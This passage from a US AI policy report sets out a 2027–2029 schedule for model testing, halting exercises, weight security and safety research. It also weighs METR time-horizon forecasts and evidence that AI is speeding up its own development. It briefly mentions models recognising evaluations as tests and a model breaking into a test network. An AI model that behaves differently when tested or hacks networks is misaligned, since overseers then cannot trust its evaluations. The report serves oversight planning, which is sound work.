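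A new president could not revoke this duty by executive order. If Congress renewed nothing, only the extra wait in paragraph (d) would lapse, and the testing would continue. The wait should be the part that expires because an unnecessary month's delay could cost a developer a great deal, while giving access for testing costs much less. The five days in paragraph (a) are based on AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took four days. That model broke into the network in all 12 runs, so its developer would have had to wait the extra month.

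Open models are about six months behind in hacking, so paragraph (d) would apply to a given level of skill for roughly half a year. CAISI would then need a harder network, and would have to start building it almost as soon as the current one came into use.

Paragraph (b) gives CAISI the most discretion, so it is the paragraph companies would be most likely to challenge in court. A judge who struck down CAISI's changes could still leave the original threshold in force, so the law would keep working even as it became outdated. Congress would have to say explicitly that it wanted this result.

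The clause also depends on money it does not provide. If Congress cut CAISI's budget, developers would still have to give access to an agency with nobody to run the tests. Congress could guard against a later cut by letting CAISI charge large developers a fee for each test.

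## A three-year schedule and how to judge its progress

The illustrative schedule below runs from January 2027 to December 2029. It assumes that AI companies keep cooperating and that Congress passes a law modelled on the SAFE AI Act in December 2027. The dates and budget shares are guesses, though some building times are based on real cases, such as the five months AISI and its partner spent on their test network.

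The shares divide a hypothetical $1 billion over the three years. The quarter for testing, $250 million, roughly matches the budget IFP wants for CAISI. The total leaves out vaccine factories and new cryptography for the whole government, which would cost far more than everything in the table. An asterisk marks work that must start first because it takes longest.

| Work | Start | Takes effect | Depends on | Share |
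|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate measures** | | | | **50%** |
| Early access to models, and tests | January 2027 | Existing tests in February, new ones from June | Companies' agreement, expert staff | 25% |
| Plans and exercises for halting a model | January 2027 | April 2027 | A contact at each developer and cloud company | 3% |
| Software repair by vetted defenders | January 2027 | April 2027 | Access to models with looser restrictions | 12% |
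| Screening of DNA orders | January 2027 | July 2027 for federally funded buyers, 2028 for everyone | Grant conditions, then the statute | 10% |
| **Institution building** | | | | **47%** |
| Statute* | January 2027 | Simplest duties in February 2028 | Votes and the president's signature | – |
| Security for model weights* | January 2027 | Quick improvements by July 2027, level 5 after 2029 | Companies and intelligence agencies | 15% |
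| Safety research* | January 2027 | First results in late 2029 | Access to unreleased models | 20% |
| Test data centre for verifying treaties* | April 2027 | First trials in 2028 | Chips, and later Chinese engineers | 12% |
| **Handover** | | | | **3%** |
| Right to pass test results to a successor | January 2027 | On signature | Wording of the early-access agreements | – |
| Statutory duties replace agreements | February 2028 | December 2028 | The statute and trained staff | 2% |
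| Independent review | July 2028 | December 2028 | Records from the first month onward | 1% |

### Working back from the deadlines

Officials can find the latest safe starting date for a piece of work by subtracting the time it takes from the date they need it. If a safety research project takes three years and turning its results into a standard takes another, the research for a standard due in December 2029 had to begin by December 2025. Research that starts in January 2027 would lead to a standard at the end of 2030. Until then, regulators will have to limit the damage a model can do without being able to check its goals.

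American elections set another deadline. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 ends in January 2029, when its unfinished bills lapse. A new president takes office on 20 January 2029, in month 25. If Congress passed SAFE in December 2027 and kept its 18-month delay, most duties would begin in June 2029. For the first five months of the new presidency, the government would still depend on agreements the president could drop in a day. The schedule therefore has the simplest duties start 60 days after enactment.

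New funding will also be slow to arrive. The federal budget year starts on 1 October, so unless Congress votes extra funds sooner, CAISI will have to rely on its current budget and borrowed staff for the first nine months.

### Task length and the legislative calendar

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

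If the trend held, the time horizon of public models would double five times in the 18 months before most of SAFE's duties would apply, from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, in May 2028. If Congress took until December 2027 to pass the law, those duties would start in June 2029, when the same trend would give a time horizon of about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

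The second figure is no basis for planning, and there are good reasons to doubt the first. To time one 860-hour task, METR would have to pay somebody for five months. Even for much shorter tasks, its researchers often have to guess how long a person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this much too low, because METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, though with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it is close to the January guess.

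The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data under different assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon of 860 hours could be anywhere from about 370 to 2,000 hours.

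Success on checkable tasks also may not carry over to other research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In an analysis of longer trends, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result.

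Evidence from inside the companies points to much shorter horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That success rate is near METR's 50 percent standard, but the tasks are about a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider at an 80 percent success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from METR's trend that the best models should have managed 26.7-hour tasks at that rate by September. This is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

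Even for a legislator who accepts all these doubts, 18 months is still a problem, because some dangerous abilities do not require long horizons. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network when the best public models had horizons of 27 hours, far below 860.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The extrapolation could also be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

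That assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than anything else did. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the company could hire the best researchers in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

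The forecasters' simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods draw on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The forecasters' main model had also failed badly, since three months earlier even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. They have not settled why it failed. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. A successful pacing policy would therefore make them wrong, but that would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

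Google's evidence is more reassuring. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described no significant speed-up in Google's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. An interview is weaker evidence than an index of capability, but the two accounts are only weeks apart.

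The companies' stated plans fall between these views. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Progress is slower in a simple METR model that IFP cites, with AI doing over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the evidence for acceleration is mainly about Anthropic, while the evidence against it is mainly about Google and OpenAI. Both sets of evidence could be accurate if Anthropic is well ahead. CAISI could help settle the question in the first month by asking Anthropic for the evidence that METR had to leave out.

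### The schedule at three speeds

In the fast case, AI replaces the best human researchers by late 2027, as Lifland's group expects. In the middle case, METR's trend holds and models reach a time horizon of 860 hours in May 2028. In the slow case, the time horizon doubles every seven months, the rate IFP gave in August, and models reach 860 hours in October 2029, still within the three years.

| Work | Fast | Middle | Slow |
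|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, halting exercises, software repair, DNA screening | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Emergency orders | Short separate bill, spring 2027 | Main statute, December 2027 | Main statute, December 2027 |
| Tests before internal use | By agreement, February 2027 | By law, February 2028 | By law, mid-2029 |
| Limits on automated research | By agreement, spring 2027 | Ready by early 2028 | Decision in 2029, with better data |
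| Safety research | Mostly six-month projects on monitoring and containment | Half short projects, half long | Mostly three-year projects |
| Verification abroad | Emergency contacts and chip counts | Test data centre in 2028 | Test data centre, then treaty talks |
| Licensing of private auditors | After the other work | 2028 | 2028 |

The timing of the first row does not change, because current models can already hack well-defended networks and outscore virologists on a written test. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with measures like these, which help in many possible futures, and changing course when signposts chosen in advance appear, as Dutch flood planners already do.

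The timing of limits on automated research differs most between the fast and slow cases. In the fast case, the limits have to be in place before Congress could plausibly pass the main statute, so the government would have to broker an agreement among the companies and give them guidance on competition law. In the slow case, an early limit would mostly hold back useful work, and officials would do better to spend two years learning which kinds of research are dangerous.

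Long research projects are more useful if AI advances slowly. A three-year grant is a poor response to a danger ten months away, even if it goes to the best scientists. The money would do more good paying existing teams to better monitor AI agents inside companies. But if AI progress is slow and the government has funded only short projects, the regulator will reach 2030 with no better way to judge a model's intentions.

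Lifland's group would object to the whole schedule. They want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development now because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. On their forecast, such an AI would arrive before most of the institution-building track meant to prepare for it is finished.

If a government prepares for fast progress that doesn't come, it wastes some money and irritates companies with rules that later expire. If it prepares for slow progress and AI advances quickly, the main duties could begin 18 months after AI replaces human researchers. The middle column is therefore a reasonable default, as long as officials draft the short emergency bill in January and keep it ready.

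Officials can also check which column best matches actual progress. By late June 2027, the longest tasks would be about 54 hours long on the slow trend and 104 on the middle one. Those figures differ by less than ErnestScribbler's possible error of 2.3 times, so a single new measurement would not show which trend is right. Officials should instead compare old and new models on the same tasks, which cancels much of the error. They should also ask companies for the figures Chan and colleagues recommend, such as AI's share of research contributions and the pace of improvement in training methods.

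### A scorecard

The scorecard separates what the government puts in, what its staff produce, and whether the country is harder to harm. The targets are invented, and a real agency would set its own after measuring where it starts.

| Kind | Measure | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CAISI staff at work, including those on loan | 60 | 100 | 184 |
| Output | Frontier models that CAISI tests before release | 60% | 90% | 100% |
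| Output | Median time from the start of an incident to a report | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outcome | Leading developers, out of five, that stop a hired team from copying their weights | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Outcome | Time from a practice order to a halted model | 24 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Outcome | Synthetic DNA orders that sellers screen | 70% | 80% | 95% |

The time a company takes to report an incident is measured from when the incident begins. If it were measured from discovery, a company that took three weeks to notice a break-in and an hour to report it would get an excellent score.

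The share of DNA orders that sellers screen only partly measures safety, because an attacker needs just one careless seller. Inspectors should also place secret test orders for harmless fragments that a good system ought to flag. Even 20 refusals in a row would not prove a system reliable, since a system that misses one in seven such orders would still refuse all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

### Decisions at months 6, 12 and 24

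**At month 6, June 2027,** the voluntary agreement is failing if a leading developer has released a model without giving CAISI time to test it, or if officials learned of a serious incident from the press. In either case, the administration should ask Congress to pass the access and reporting duties as a short, separate bill. If CAISI has the models but too few people to test them, a new law will not help. CAISI should instead borrow specialists from the national laboratories and test fewer models more thoroughly.

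A poor result in the halting exercise needs the quickest response. If any developer takes more than a day to stop a model, the government should require it to keep a named engineer on call at all hours and repeat the exercise within a month. This costs very little and would matter at any of the three speeds.

**Month 12, December 2027.** If the statute is still stuck in committee, its sponsors should cut it down to testing, incident reports and emergency orders, with an end date on the orders. Disputes about private auditors can wait. Because 2028 is an election year and the last year of that Congress, a broad bill that stalled in 2027 will probably not pass then.

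Progress would be harder to judge if CAISI had tested nine out of ten models but no developer had changed anything as a result. The models may have been safe. But if testers had reported serious problems, the government should stop expanding the tests and work on giving someone the power to act on the findings. Likewise, if only one developer in five can stop the hired thieves, more money for security should come with a deadline for passing the exercise.

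**Month 24, December 2028.** The main question is whether the protections will survive when the new president takes office the following month. If they still rest on agreements, officials should ask companies to renew their promises through 2029. Renewal would keep the companies from treating the inauguration as the end of their commitments, though it would not bind the new administration.

If the statute has passed but the new regulator is struggling, CAISI and the regulator should test the same model separately and compare results. If the regulator misses problems that CAISI finds, CAISI should keep the work until the regulator is ready. A developer that still cannot protect its model weights should not let its next model work unsupervised on a successor, and the regulator should enforce this through its power over internal use.

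The plan should also change if the evidence is reassuring. If two years of unredacted company data show no acceleration, the government should drop its preparations for limiting automated research and move that effort into long-term safety research.

### Activity that is not safety

The inputs and outputs can mislead as measures of progress, but officials will be tempted to report them because they rise steadily and are easy to count. Google's own figures show that AI wrote most of the company's code without clearly making its AI progress faster. OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

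A testing agency could make the same mistake by running hundreds of evaluations that every modern model passes or recognises as tests. It would be running more tests but would be less likely to find a new danger. To discourage this, CAISI should retire tests that no longer distinguish between models. For each serious finding, it should also record who received it, what they changed, and whether the problem remained when testers tried again.

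Even good results on the outcome measures do not translate directly into a percentage of risk removed. If the number of developers that defeat the hired thieves rises from one in five to four in five, the country is clearly better protected against thieves of that skill. The result is much weaker evidence of protection against a foreign intelligence agency, which might steal from the fifth developer. A sensible report to Congress would give the score, describe the attackers that the exercise imitated, and estimate the probability of catastrophe separately, with its own range.

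All of these comparisons need a starting point. CISA lost the chance to show what its chemical-plant rules had achieved, partly because it did not keep the inspection data in usable form. The government should therefore collect all the scorecard data once in January 2027, before the new measures begin to work, and give GAO a copy in case the programme that collected the data closes.
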